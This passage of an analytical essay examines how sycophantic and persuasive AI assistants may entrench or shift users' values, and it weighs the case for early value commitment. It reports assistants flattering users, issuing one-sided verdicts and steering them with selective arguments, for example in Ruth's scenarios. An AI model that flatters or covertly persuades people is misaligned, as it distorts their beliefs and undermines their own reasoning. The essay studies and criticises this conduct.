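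The assistant mostly issued verdicts. Most often it judged someone's character, usually that of a person in the user's life, but it also told users what to do and whether they had acted rightly. Sycophantic validation was the leading mechanism in a different category, where the AI risked distorting users' beliefs about the facts.

However, a verdict can also validate the user. In the summaries of severe cases, the assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", told users that their feelings were valid and, in one group, presented affairs as choosing authenticity. These verdicts mostly favoured the person asking. The researchers counted what kind of judgment the assistant made but not whether the user already agreed with it. A man who was told that his wife was manipulative may have become more entrenched if he was already sure of it, or acquired a new opinion of his marriage if he was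 unsure.

Users nearly always asked for these judgments, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back. Anthropic says that people voluntarily cede their judgment and Claude obliges, and concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough. That seems right, because an assistant could give Omar an impartial verdict on the soup and still leave him with no practice in working out what he owes his sister.

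### Weak views and strong ones

Plausibly, an assistant mostly persuades people whose views are weak or unformed and mostly mirrors people who state strong ones. When someone has no opinion to agree with, the assistant's default views shape its answer. It can echo a firm conviction, and people who hold one are presumably harder to persuade.

The first half of this fits the evidence fairly well. Few people have a settled view on selling a laptop to an uncle, and a bare recommendation seemed enough to sway them. In the earlier experiment with 30 decisions, an ordinary chatbot also influenced people on questions many of them had probably never considered.

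The second half contains two claims. The first, about assistants, has some support from AISI's finding that users who claim to be certain get more sycophantic answers. The second, that people with strong views are hard to move, has much weaker support. Conspiracy theories are often deeply held, yet short conversations weakened belief in them for months. In the experiment on feminism, opponents of the model's default position moved more than its supporters, although being far from the model's position isn't quite the same as holding a view strongly.

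Strong views may protect people from persuasion mainly by making assistants less likely to argue with them. If so, the protection disappears when a third party instructs the assistant to argue, and while it lasts it keeps out good objections as well as bad influence.

The model's defaults also affect how often it engages with users' reasons. When Frantzi and colleagues told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the stated reasons of 92% of the users who agreed but only 24% of those who didn't. With the opposite instruction, it addressed the reasons of 83% of the users who disagreed. If the model argues more readily for one side, Helen and Omar might get different treatment even when they state their views equally firmly.

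### Does agreement make later persuasion easier?

If Ruth comes to trust an assistant because it agrees with her, she may be more willing to accept a new view from it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* assumes a version of this in its model, where assistants that match their users' values earn more trust and so have more influence. Cheng and colleagues support the link between agreement and trust, since they found that people put more moral trust in the chatbot that approved of them.

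There is less evidence for the second step. In the studies by Landes and colleagues, people followed advisers they trusted less as readily as those they trusted more. In Hong Kong, participants liked the chatbot that changed moral judgments no more than the neutral one. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning technique that relies on sympathetic listening and sharing experiences. It was less persuasive than just telling the model to be persuasive. That result doesn't show that rapport is useless, because the canvassing prompt may have left less room for facts.

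*Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence on the other side. Conversations that already carried a risk of distortion were more likely to show signs of actual harm if the user treated the AI as an authority or was attached to it. This is only a correlation, and people in distress may be both more attached and more easily influenced. But it comes from people's real relationships with an assistant, whereas the experiments allowed at most a few minutes for trust to develop.

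Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to spend weeks with an assistant that either agrees with them or disagrees honestly, and then had that assistant try to persuade them. The idea that flattery prepares people for persuasion is therefore still a conjecture, and the short experiments count somewhat against it. Trust might still matter indirectly. If a user enjoys talking to the assistant and stops asking friends, the assistant will have more chances to influence the user, even if each conversation is no more persuasive than before.

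Agreement could also preserve a change of opinion that persuasion has produced. More than half of the political shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured disappeared within a month, presumably because people forgot the arguments or heard others. An assistant that remembered Ruth's new opinion and kept affirming it might stop it from fading. This too is untested, but it would require only an assistant with memory and a tendency to agree, without any special trust from Ruth.

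### Feeling confirmed while growing alike

Flattery and persuasion could also combine across a whole population. Each person might feel that the assistant shares their outlook, while the model's defaults slowly draw everyone towards the same views.

The experiment on feminism found a small, short-lived version of this. Two people who started five points apart would be expected to end about 4.5 points apart if they talked to the model with no assigned position, compared with 5.1 if they had no such conversation. People who talked to that model also felt more in agreement with it than people whose model argued that feminism had gone too far felt with theirs. In the experiment with 30 decisions, people also converged while growing more certain, but both sides moved, so the most likely cause was new information rather than a single default.

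These findings fall well short of showing that a population's views have permanently become more alike. Frantzi and colleagues tested one model on one topic and measured opinions immediately after the conversation. Qiu and colleagues found a drop in diversity around changes of model, but that evidence is only suggestive. Companies may also train models with different defaults, which could make their users' views diverge.

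If the effect did last, people would have trouble noticing it. Helen and Omar could each truthfully say that their assistant had always taken their views seriously, and neither would learn from their own conversations that the other had been moving the same way.

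## Does the risk of entrenchment weaken the case for early commitment?

Anyone alarmed by this prospect may be drawn to early commitment, as a way to protect people's values before assistants move them any further. Set out in full, the argument for it runs as follows:

1. AI will change what people value through processes they would not endorse.
2. Fixing present values now would prevent this.
3. Present values are a better guide than the ones people would reach by reflecting under AI's influence.
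4. So people should fix their present values now.

Ruth could do this for herself by telling her assistant to hold her to giving 2% of her salary to poor strangers and to refuse any later request to change the figure. A government could do it for a country by requiring every AI system to uphold the present constitution and refuse to help anyone amend it.

Lukas Gloor, who has written a nine-part series of essays on moral anti-realism, defends the claim that present values are the better guide. In a discussion with Wei Dai under the forum post *Reminder*, Gloor thought it legitimate for people to trust their present moral intuitions more than "the safety of some AI-aided reflection procedure". Gloor also expected that giving people obedient AIs and leaving them to reflect would probably go badly. But Gloor was defending a person's right to hold firm convictions and did not propose freezing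 a society's values, which would need separate support.

### Why present convictions might be the better guide

*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay in Gloor's series, gives the reasons in detail. It describes hypothetical, nearly perfect conditions for reflection, such as a cosy mansion by a lake with a superintelligent adviser that tries to be neutral. You could talk to simulated philosophers, or find out what you would have thought if you had read the same books in a different order. The values you settled on would be your idealised values.

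However, you would have to make many choices, each of which could affect where you ended up. If you reflected alone, loneliness might distort your judgment, but if you brought friends, you might drift towards their views. You would also have to choose which arguments to hear first and whether to let the adviser enhance your mind. Gloor argues that if people are competent to make these choices, they may be just as competent to form moral convictions, which they have more practice doing. Ruth, for example, has thought about what she owes her family since she was a child but has never designed a series of simulated experiences.

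Reflection could also go wrong. The adviser might put subtle pressure on people, especially if it mistakenly thought it knew their values better than they did. Some arguments might persuade people by exploiting quirks of the human mind. Gloor imagines candy so delicious that many people would give up all their other values to eat more of it, and this might feel to them like being convinced of a new morality. Someone overwhelmed by the options might impulsively lock in some values just to be done.

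Giving up a conviction is also a loss. Gloor compares coherent moral views to mountains. A realist thinks there is only one mountain, while an anti-realist sees several but may already consider one their own. If that person returned to open-minded reflection, they would give up something they care about, and Gloor thinks this would be as bad as missing the moral truth would be if there were one.

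Dai asked why anyone should settle these questions now, when people will later have much better tools for thinking about them. For example, they might be able to ask what they would conclude if they adopted certain assumptions and thought for a hundred years. Dai also asked whether Gloor would have advised people a thousand years ago to lock in their ways of reasoning. Gloor answered that some questions already seem clear, and that a far more intelligent version of Dai might find the larger number of considerations just as disorienting. Waiting also has drawbacks, since Gloor would have been less motivated and had fewer ideas without a settled aim of reducing suffering.

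That last point is a reason to act on a conviction, but acting on it doesn't require making it permanent. Ruth can give 2% of her salary wholeheartedly this year and still reconsider the figure next year. The risk that reflection will go wrong is a better reason for fixing values, because it applies even to someone in no hurry to act.

Gloor doesn't recommend firm convictions for everyone, and thinks very few people should be completely closed or completely open to reflection. Gloor considers it reasonable to form convictions early if you can't help having them and understand the alternatives well, for instance if you could describe a rival view so convincingly that its supporters would take you for one of them. It is also reasonable if you don't trust yourself to resist unwanted changes while reflecting, and the views at risk are very important to you. But Gloor considers it a mistake to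 form convictions early because you think anti-realism means you can never be wrong about your values in a way that matters to you.

### If assistants mostly agree with people

Most of the dangers on Gloor's list involve people being moved away from their values. If assistants mostly reflect people's values back to them, these dangers are smaller, and the concern that AI will change people's values is less urgent. But an assistant that agrees with people can still shift their values, as the experiment on feminism showed.

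People who have thought about the danger also disagree about its size. In an exchange with Dai, a researcher who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI persuasion at about 1 in 1,000, using numbers the researcher admitted were made up. For such a catastrophe to happen, people would have to choose to use AI this way, AI would have to be better at persuading people than at defending them, and the results would have to be extremely bad. The researcher thought misaligned AI was about 100 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe, while Dai thought misalignment was only one to five times as likely to be a problem on this scale. Persuasion could still do plenty of harm without ruining humanity's prospects, so the case for early commitment doesn't depend on Dai being right. But acting immediately is justified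 only if the danger is both serious and near.

Defenders of early commitment could fairly point out that sycophancy also reduces what people gain by waiting. Suppose that in each year she waits, Ruth has a 5% chance of a bad change in her values, which would lose her 4 points on some scale, and a 4% chance of a good one, which would gain her 3. On average, she then loses 0.20 points a year and gains 0.12, a net loss of 0.08. Now suppose her assistant agrees with her so reliably that the chance of each change falls to 1%. She then loses 0.04 and gains 0.03, a net loss of 0.01. She should still commit, but she loses only an eighth as much with each year of delay. So sycophancy can make commitment less urgent without making it a mistake. Waiting would become the better choice if sycophancy blocked bad changes much more than good ones, but sycophantic assistants have no obvious tendency to do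 that.

If Ruth's assistant keeps her values as they are, committing to them also gains her very little. She would give 2% in five years' time with or without the commitment. Without it, though, she could still change her mind if she met a frank friend or switched to a blunter assistant. Committing would turn her entrenched view into a locked-in one, at least as far as her giving is concerned.

Sycophancy could also defeat the commitment. Fixed values still need someone to apply them to new cases, which is why *AGI and Lock-in* proposed preserving whole minds instead of a written text. Suppose Ruth has promised 2% to strangers in need and then has a difficult year. She asks her assistant whether a loan to her cousin's failing café counts, since she hardly knows him. A sycophantic assistant will find a reading of her promise that allows it. After ten such years, most of the money will be going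 to relatives, even though the wording of her promise hasn't changed.

Early commitment would therefore work only if assistants could refuse their users' requests and keep refusing. This takes more than adding an instruction, since Luthra found that models told to be honest soon went back to affirming a simulated user's delusions. Such assistants would also give people somewhat less reason to fear reflecting with AI, because an assistant that can tell Ruth that the café doesn't count may also be able to tell her that her argument is weak. But it could still be biased or manipulative, so part of the reason for committing early would remain.

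### How flattery affects the decision to commit

People are more willing to make a value permanent when they feel sure of it, and sycophancy can make them feel surer without giving them better reasons. Suppose fixing Ruth's view is worth 1 if she would endorse it after reflecting under good conditions, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that reflection has a 20% chance of going wrong in one of the ways Gloor describes, which would be worth 0, and otherwise leads her to the view she would endorse. Reflecting is then worth 0.8 on average, so she should fix her view only if she is more than 80% sure of it.

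If she has good grounds for being only 60% sure, she should reflect. But three one-sided arguments from her assistant could raise her confidence to 92%, as in the earlier example about aid. She would then commit to her view and expect a result worth 0.92. On the evidence she had, it would be worth only 0.6, so the flattery would have lost her 0.2 compared with reflecting. She would not notice the mistake, because by her own estimate she had chosen well.

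A defender of early commitment could reply that the 0.8 is too high. If Ruth has to reflect with the same sycophantic assistant, it will probably lead her back to the view she started with, and reflecting will be worth little more than the 0.6 she could get by committing now. This objection is fair, and it shows that sycophancy both makes people too sure of their present values and makes AI-aided reflection a worse guide. But sycophancy doesn't make early commitment any better, and Ruth would still gain by finding some other way to reflect.

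Gloor's requirement that people understand the alternatives gives some protection against false confidence, but how much depends on who checks their understanding. If Ruth tries to explain the case for donating half her income, people who donate half of theirs can tell her that she has left out their main reason. Her assistant may instead praise her for being fair.

The argument for early commitment also assumes that people's present values are still their own. That would have been easier to accept before anyone used these assistants. After Ruth's five years of Sunday conversations, her present values reflect whatever influence the assistant has had on them. She could commit instead to the values she held at the start, but that would also discard what she learned in Malawi.

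Dai's draft essay under *Reminder* raises a doubt that would remain even if nobody had ever used an assistant. Dai says that ordinary contact with others can change many people's values in arbitrary and even extreme ways, and that many of these people have no interest in careful philosophical thinking. Dai worries that if AI gave them godlike powers, they would shape the universe according to "essentially random values". Locking in their values early would not help much if those values were already random. If Omar's opinion about immigration depends mainly on which colleagues he had lunch with this month, there is no reason to prefer this month's opinion to next month's.

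This is less of a problem for a whole society. Many individual changes cancel out, and a constitution or a long-standing law against torture may have survived generations of argument. But a society has to agree on what to commit to, and flattery makes that harder. If Helen and Omar hold opposing views about eating meat and are each 60% sure, they might accept a compromise that parliament reviews every ten years. If their assistants make them both 95% sure, each will have more reason to want a permanent law and be less willing to accept the other's version. Whichever side happens to be in power may then settle the question for good.

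### Asking an AI to guard against change

People might also commit without being persuaded by an argument for commitment. In the exchange about AI persuasion, one of Dai's examples was a person who asks an AI to help them become more faithful to a religion, cause or morality. The alignment researcher thought this seemed fine, and that the AI might warn the person about the risks first. The researcher's view was that it wouldn't be terrible if a few people locked in bad values, as long as the vast majority did not.

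Dai was less sure that only a few people would lock in their values. People gain status by showing loyalty to their group's cause, so if some members win admiration by having an AI lock in their values, others may copy them to avoid falling behind. This could happen suddenly, or gradually through a series of requests that each make people's values harder to change. The researcher replied that people would certainly use AI to compete for status, but most would not want to lose the ability to change their minds. The values that earn status change over time, so someone who had locked in today's would do badly later. Dai answered that most people don't think that far ahead.

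Dai also suspected that competition would push people into committing. AIs that work for different people might gain an advantage by merging, and people might have to write down exactly what they value before their AIs could merge. The least cautious people would do this first, and the rest might have to follow. The researcher thought this was plausible, but thought that AIs could cooperate without a complete statement of anyone's values. For instance, each person could get a budget of points to spend on the decisions they cared about most.

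The researcher may well be right that few people would knowingly give up the ability to change their minds. Most people who join a party or a church want to be able to leave. But sycophantic assistants can entrench people who never asked for it, such as Priya, the new vegetarian. The researcher's answer also relies on the AI giving a warning, which a sycophantic assistant would probably leave out or soften. If Miriam asks for help becoming more steadfast in her faith, it may simply tell her how admirable that is. Still, she and Priya could change their minds later, which they could not do if an AI had locked in their values.

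Dai fears that people might ask their AIs to protect them from value drift. Those AIs would need to tell drift from progress, and one of Dai's examples shows why this is hard. Suppose Ruth's assistant screens her messages and flags anything a friend would be unlikely to write unless a hostile AI had influenced them. A friend comes home from Malawi with a new view of what rich people owe the poor and wants to write to Ruth about it. Her assistant would have trouble distinguishing this change of view from manipulation. The friend's own assistant might even warn that Ruth's assistant would treat the message as suspicious. If everyone used such filters, the ideas that spread would depend on what the filters predicted people would think, and people who wanted to improve the filters would look suspicious too.

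Another researcher, who discussed this with Dai, was more hopeful. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will push Ruth towards some conclusion, an equally capable AI on her side should be able to predict it too. After several such messages, it should notice that they all push the same way. The researcher conceded that this is harder when the right conclusion depends on things only other people know, such as something a friend has seen and Ruth hasn't. The researcher thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, even though it didn't seem especially hard in principle.

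A sycophantic guard would do worse than either of them imagined, because it would let the user decide what counts as drift. While Ruth was attached to her old view, it would call her doubts drift and help her get rid of them, but if she became enthusiastic about a new view, it would call that progress. People who want protection from drift therefore need an assistant that is willing to displease them.

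### Three answers from a defender

Defenders of early commitment can answer that an assistant which agrees with people now may later persuade them to change their values. This is true, and people can't rely on committing when the persuasion begins, because they may not notice it, and once it has worked they will no longer want to protect their old values. This is the most convincing of the three answers because it doesn't depend on what assistants do now.

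However, it supports being ready to commit more than it supports committing now. Ruth could write down what she values and why, leave a copy with her sister, and ask her sister to tell her if she seems to have changed for no good reason. A country could require a large majority and a long delay before anyone changed its basic laws. These measures would slow a persuader without ruling out change. They might fail against a very powerful persuader, so someone who expects persuasion to be overwhelming and sudden still has a reason to go further.

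A defender of early commitment may also say that if flattery makes people's views more extreme, they should commit sooner, before their views shift further. For example, if Carl had committed to the modest tax cut he first wanted, his sister's clinic and the music teacher at his old school would have been safer.

This answer is right about Carl, but it applies only where flattery makes views more extreme. In the experiments, chatbots instructed to validate people sometimes had this effect, but ordinary ones did not. Carl's commitment would also be a problem if the country later had a good reason to raise taxes, because it would still bind him. He could have avoided both problems by using a franker assistant.

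Finally, an anti-realist might say that someone content with their values loses nothing by making them permanent, because there is no independent moral truth for them to miss.

Gloor, who is an anti-realist, rejects the simple form of this answer. In the thread under *Reminder*, Gloor says that a 14-year-old who adopts Ayn Rand's philosophy after reading a single book can be making a philosophical mistake. Gloor's slogan is that morality is real but under-defined, meaning that several answers may be defensible while others are clearly wrong. An anti-realist can therefore be content and still hold values that they would give up after reflecting under good conditions. Flattery makes contentment an even less reliable sign that all is well, because flatterers are good at making people feel content.

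A more careful form of the answer concerns people who have already reflected and formed a conviction. Some anti-realists act as if realism were true, because they think their choices would matter more if it were. This gives them a reason to keep an open mind, so that they can recognise any moral truth there is. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* argues that this reasoning has little extra force for people who already have a conviction, because they would be giving up something that matters just as much to them. That seems reasonable for someone who reached the conviction by considering the alternatives. But someone whom an assistant has talked into feeling convinced will think they are exempt, even though they are among the people who most need to keep thinking.

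Most people can't be certain which of these accounts of morality is right. Gloor (2022) argues in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* that people who are unsure what morality requires should not be confident realists, because it is hard to be sure that a moral reality exists if you can't see clearly what it is like. Dai thinks nobody should be very confident about such questions yet. If so, people deciding whether to commit should allow that their present values may be mistaken in the realist's sense as well as by their own standards.

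### A worked example

Invented numbers can help show how much sycophancy should change the decision. Suppose people can either lock in their values now or leave them open, and we score how good their values turn out to be from 0 to 1. Locking them in scores 0.6 whatever AI assistants do, because present values are decent but have faults that people could correct. Leaving them open scores 0.2 if assistants push people's values in some direction, 0.55 if they mirror those values, and 0.9 if they do neither.

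People could also try to protect reflection, which means preserving the conditions that let them revise their values for reasons they accept. For instance, developers could train assistants to help users reflect, as the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Suppose such an attempt works with probability q. If it works, the score is 0.9, and if it fails, people are no worse off than if they had left their values open.

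| | Fix values now | Leave them open | Try to protect reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pushes values | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7q |
| AI mirrors values | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 + 0.35q |
| AI does neither | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average if the chances are 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.6 | 0.445 | 0.445 + 0.455q |
| Average if the chances are 20%, 60% and 20% | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 + 0.35q |

Someone who thinks AI will probably push people's values might give pushing a 50% chance, mirroring 30% and neither 20%. Fixing values is then better than leaving them open by 0.155. If they see evidence of sycophancy, they might change the chances to 20%, 60% and 20%, which reduces the advantage of fixing to 0.05. With the chance of neither held at 20%, the chance of pushing would have to fall below about 6% before leaving values open became the better choice. So evidence that assistants flatter people weakens the case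 for early commitment over doing nothing, but on these numbers it doesn't overturn it.

Protecting reflection does better, and beats fixing if q is above about 0.34 with the first set of chances or about 0.14 with the second. The more likely mirroring is, the less reliable the protection has to be, because people lose less if it fails. But this assumes that a failed attempt does no extra harm, which may be too optimistic. A badly designed filter, like the one Dai describes, could leave people worse off than no protection. If a failed attempt scored 0.3, q would have to be above 0.5 with either set of chances.

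The choice between fixing values and leaving them open also depends on small differences between guesses. Mirroring scores slightly less than fixing here because flattery may make values more extreme, as it did Carl's. But mirrored values can still change later, unlike fixed ones, which might justify a higher score. If mirroring scored 0.65 instead of 0.55, leaving values open would score 0.61 with the second set of chances and narrowly beat fixing.

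The 0.6 for fixing values is also questionable, because people must estimate how good their present values are, and flattery probably makes them guess too high. If the true figure were 0.5, leaving values open would be better under the second set of chances (0.55 to 0.5) but still worse under the first (0.445 to 0.5). Sycophancy therefore weakens the case for early commitment in two ways: it makes drift less likely, and it leads people to overrate the values they would commit to. Together, these effects can reverse the decision even when neither would alone.

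The table also leaves out commitments that expire. The more hopeful of the two researchers wanted people to put off most moral deliberation until after a period of very rapid technological change, and to resume it once they could trust one another. By the table's numbers, people who fixed their values for that period would score 0.6 if they never reopened the questions and 0.9 if they reopened them successfully. This looks better than fixing values permanently, but it assumes that reopening the questions would never make things worse and that people would want to reopen them. Anyone who benefited from the fixed values would have a reason to keep them, and people who had spent those years with agreeable assistants might see nothing left to discuss.

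All these scores are relative to what the people concerned would endorse after reflecting under good conditions, which is why their present values score only 0.6. If the standard were the values they hold now, fixing them would score 1 by definition, and no argument about sycophancy could count against it. A realist could keep the table and treat the scores as measuring closeness to the moral truth. Someone with a firm conviction of the kind Gloor defends might score fixing it much higher than 0.6, and the table gives them no reason to change that score unless flattery helped to produce the conviction.

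The standard also leaves out everyone else the commitment affects. Suppose Josiah, the abolitionist, could have permanently fixed his values in his country's laws in 1840. Slavery would have been banned forever, but formerly enslaved people would have been barred from voting forever too. Josiah might have been content with that for the rest of his life. The freed people would have had good reason to score the commitment lower than he did, and to want the ban on slavery made permanent but the ban on their voting left open to change.

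## Protecting reflection instead of present values

A permanent ban on slavery in Josiah's laws would protect content by keeping a particular value as it is. Letting people reconsider the ban on voting would protect reflection. A society can do some of each, but anyone worried about AI who wants to protect reflection needs to know what that involves.

For Ruth, protecting reflection involves at least four things. She needs to hear considerations against her view, including some she hasn't asked for. Her confidence has to rest on reasons, not on compliments or arguments an assistant picked to suit her. She needs a way to notice if an assistant has steered her. And she has to be able to act on a change of mind, which she couldn't do if she had told an AI to refuse any later request to change her giving.

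Noticing is probably the hardest of these. It would help if Ruth wrote down every January what she thinks and what would change her mind. She could also put her question to the assistant in a new conversation and claim to hold the opposite view. If it supports that view just as warmly, she will know that its agreement is little evidence that she is right. This test exposes flattery but not a fixed leaning, because an assistant that always favours giving more would do so in both conversations. To detect that, she would have to ask other people, or a model from another company.

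Someone with all four protections might still hold the same view for life. Ammann's arguments for the freedom to revise one's values support these protections, but don't settle how much a person should reflect.

### When to keep reflecting and when to act

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor makes the answer depend partly on whether people's idealised values are already there to discover. Suppose Ruth could go through ideal reflection a hundred times, with small differences such as which books she read first. If she reached the same view every time, she would have good reason to distrust her present intuitions and defer to reflection, much as a realist might. But if she settled on giving 2% of her salary in half the runs and 10% in the rest, her values would be under-defined, meaning that nothing about her determines which view is really hers.

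Gloor thinks reflection involves both discovery and commitment. People discover things when they reflect, such as options they had never considered. But reflection that stays completely open may never end, so at some point people have to commit to some principles. Gloor compares this to athletic fitness. Marathon runners and sprinters are both fit, and a committed marathon runner has no reason to quit just because sprinters exist, but someone who has tried neither may still have reason to consider both.

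Gloor therefore recommends different amounts of reflection to different people. People have good reason to keep an open mind if they have tried to form a view and still feel unsure, or if they suspect that their picture of the options is badly incomplete. Many intelligent and decent people in the past failed to recognise moral catastrophes in their own time, which supports that suspicion. Gloor thinks it is a mistake to put off forming a view only because other people have different intuitions, or because you have never practised forming one. It is also a mistake to do so on the unexamined assumption that nothing matters if moral realism is false.

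Reflecting now is worthwhile if what people learn about their values is worth more than what they lose by waiting. Ruth loses little, because she can keep giving 2% while she thinks. If a clinic will close unless it gets money this month, she should act on her present view. She should be much slower to make a choice she can't undo.

Dai objected that there seemed to be no way to form a moral conviction and keep it, because a persuasive argument might come along later. The only protection Dai could think of was to hard-code a block against such arguments, which seemed dangerous. Gloor replied that a conviction is much weaker than a hard-coded block. People with convictions are very confident that they won't change their minds, and they want to avoid changing them for reasons they wouldn't endorse, but they remain open to an unlikely change through a process they would endorse. This reply succeeds,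 and it means that Ruth can have firm convictions and still want to protect her ability to revise them.

### Should an adviser keep to old values or follow new ones?

An assistant that helps people live by their own values also needs a way to respond when those values seem to change. The Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025) calls this the anchoring problem in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*. Lang imagines a personal adviser that builds one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, then gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them.

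Suppose a lapsing vegetarian is staying with a generous host who offers her a meat dish. She asks her AI adviser what to do, and it reminds her of the strict vegetarian she wants to be. She replies that she doesn't recognise herself in that description. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have changed her mind about meat. She may also still think that eating it is wrong, but want an excuse because the food smells good.

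If the adviser holds her to the values she started with, it may treat a real change of mind as weakness, but if it accepts whatever she now says, it will endorse every excuse. A sycophantic assistant makes the second mistake, whereas the AI guards that Dai worries about might make the first.

Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user work out together what has happened, and each can ask the other for reasons. The adviser might ask the vegetarian whether she ever believed that eating meat was wrong, what she felt when it reminded her, and whether she has found her principles too demanding before and kept to them anyway. A sudden, major and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one with an obvious cause. She has to show only that her new values are now hers, not that they are correct. The adviser can't forbid her to eat the meat, but it can wait to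 update its picture of her until they have talked it through and the evidence is clear.

Her feelings may provide clues. If she feels she is betraying herself, she is probably making an excuse, but if her old ideal seems to belong to somebody else, she has probably changed. Lang warns that such clues can mislead. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he believes he ought to turn him in. An adviser that always supported Huck's considered judgment would have told him to turn Jim in. Lang therefore thinks advisers should support people's considered values by default but allow that a feeling someone can't yet defend may be the beginning of a better view.

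Adaptive alignment is the proposal that an assistant should loosen its hold on users who are far from the values that suit them. Co-reasoning has the advantage that the assistant doesn't need to measure that distance. But it requires users to be reasonably honest and to understand themselves fairly well, and Lang acknowledges that people with very little self-insight would need something else.

Lang's rules also leave room for entrenchment, because users have to explain why their values have changed but not why they have stayed the same. The adviser would point out any conflict between Ruth's values and her behaviour, but there may be none, since she gives exactly what she thinks she owes. It could talk with her for five years without questioning her view. To close this gap, the adviser could also ask for an explanation when a view *doesn't* change. If Ruth once said that a well-run clinic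 would count against her view, and she has since seen one without changing her mind, the adviser should ask her why.

### Encouraging people to look again

Ordinary assistants could do some of this without building a model of anyone's ideal self. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) want AI systems to encourage users to think carefully about their values and avoid locking themselves into a narrow worldview. They argue that developers have more freedom to design for this than it seems, because people often come to an assistant without knowing exactly what they want. For example, someone who asks whom to vote for may have only weak opinions about the candidates and how to choose between them, and would be happy with many kinds of answer.

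In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill placed assistants on a spectrum from a hammer, which does whatever its owner wants, to an AI that has its own goals and helps people only when it suits those goals. He wants something in between, with broad and uncontroversial social concerns but no particular moral view to promote. Wiblin said that many people would find it creepy for an assistant to weigh their requests against a plan to make them better people, especially if its designers had values they disliked.

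Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) contains draft instructions that partly answer this concern. This exploratory note, based on a couple of days' work, compares the advice Forethought hoped for with what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave in a few scenarios. In one, an aide to a US senator asks which health bills to prioritise, given that the senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular at home. Forethought wants the assistant to answer that question first, then add, explicitly as a separate point, that a bill on pandemic preparedness could matter enormously even though it wouldn't win many votes. The aide can see that this point comes from the assistant and is free to ignore it.

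Under the draft, assistants should also disagree openly, suggest options the user has missed, and ask whether to take more time over an important decision or involve more people in it. The models that Forethought tried tended to start a detailed analysis of the question as the user framed it, even when they had too little information about the situation.

The draft could let sycophancy back in by telling the assistant not to challenge how users see a question if they would find that frustrating, and to be slower to raise new considerations with people who are unlikely to be receptive. This spares people lectures, but it also means that less receptive people will be challenged less, and entrenched people are likely to be the least receptive. Forethought also suggests asking whether the user would thank the assistant for the challenge "either now or in hindsight". Hindsight is the better guide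 for someone like Priya, who enjoys having her doubts soothed but might later wish she had thought about them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic wrote mainly for Claude to read, prohibits "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people. This rules out much passive sycophancy. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, explained in an interview for Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling people something hard to hear, without being harsh, can be a way of caring about them. She added that people like others to look out for them without being paternalistic.

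In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, OpenAI told them not to say yes to everything "like a sycophant" and to push back politely when a request went against the user's best interests. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents that version as a commitment to people's freedom to explore and debate ideas. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", assistants are to leave decisions to users and not steer them in pursuit of an agenda. The October version, *Model Spec* (2025), also includes the aim of maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible.

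According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October version also added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Nobody can override this section in a conversation, even a user who wants the assistant to replace their friends. It may do as much for reflection as the rules about flattery, because friends and relatives raise objections that an assistant wouldn't think of. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. That would help someone who is wrong about whether aid arrives, but not someone whose view contains no factual mistake.

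These rules describe what the companies want, but their models may behave differently, as Anthropic admits about Claude. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering GPT-4o update about ten weeks after it had told its models not to be sycophantic.

### One question and three conversations

Suppose Ruth has just come back from Malawi. She tells her AI assistant that she gives 2% of her salary to people abroad. A clinic she saw in Malawi has made her wonder whether this is too little, but she also thinks her family and town come first. She asks whether she is being selfish.

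A flattering assistant tells Ruth that a selfish person would never ask. It says she is right to look after her own people, and that one clinic doesn't show much about aid in general. When she mentions the friend who called her complacent, it says the friend sounds judgmental. Ruth feels better and goes to make lunch.

A persuasive assistant that favours giving more begins by praising Ruth's honesty. It then describes what a few hundred pounds could do at a clinic like the one she saw, and asks how she would explain her 2% to a mother waiting there. When Ruth says that her family comes first, it agrees that her family matters, but adds that they would hardly notice another 8%. It offers to set up the payment, and by lunchtime she has raised her giving to 10%. Everything it told her about the clinic may be accurate, but it didn't mention how uncertain such estimates are, or that she has promised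 to help with her daughter's university fees.

An assistant that reasons with Ruth asks what bothered her about the clinic. She says she used to think that aid rarely arrived. The assistant reminds her that she has always given two reasons for her 2%, that aid fails and that her own people have a stronger claim. It asks whether the second reason would be enough if aid worked, and she thinks it would. The assistant then brings up the injured stranger she would stop to help and the hospital bed she wouldn't leave, and she admits that the two cases support different conclusions.

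When she asks for its opinion, it says it leans towards her giving somewhat more and explains why. It also gives the best argument it knows for staying at 2%. It suggests she talk to the nurse who runs the clinic and perhaps phone her friend. Ruth stays at 2% for now, but writes down that she will give more if the clinic is still running well in a year.

| | Flattering assistant | Persuasive assistant | Assistant that reasons with her |
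|---|---|---|---|
| What Ruth gives afterwards | 2% | 10% | 2%, with a date to reconsider |
| Considerations against her view | Only her own, which it dismissed | Many | Several, along with some in favour |
| What her confidence rests on | Reassurance | A one-sided case | Reasons she has tested on particular cases |
| Whether she can notice steering | Only if she checks for it | Only if she checks for it | More easily, because it told her which way it leans |
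| Whether she can revise | Yes, but she has no reason to | Yes, but she may not think to | Yes, and she knows what would make her do it |

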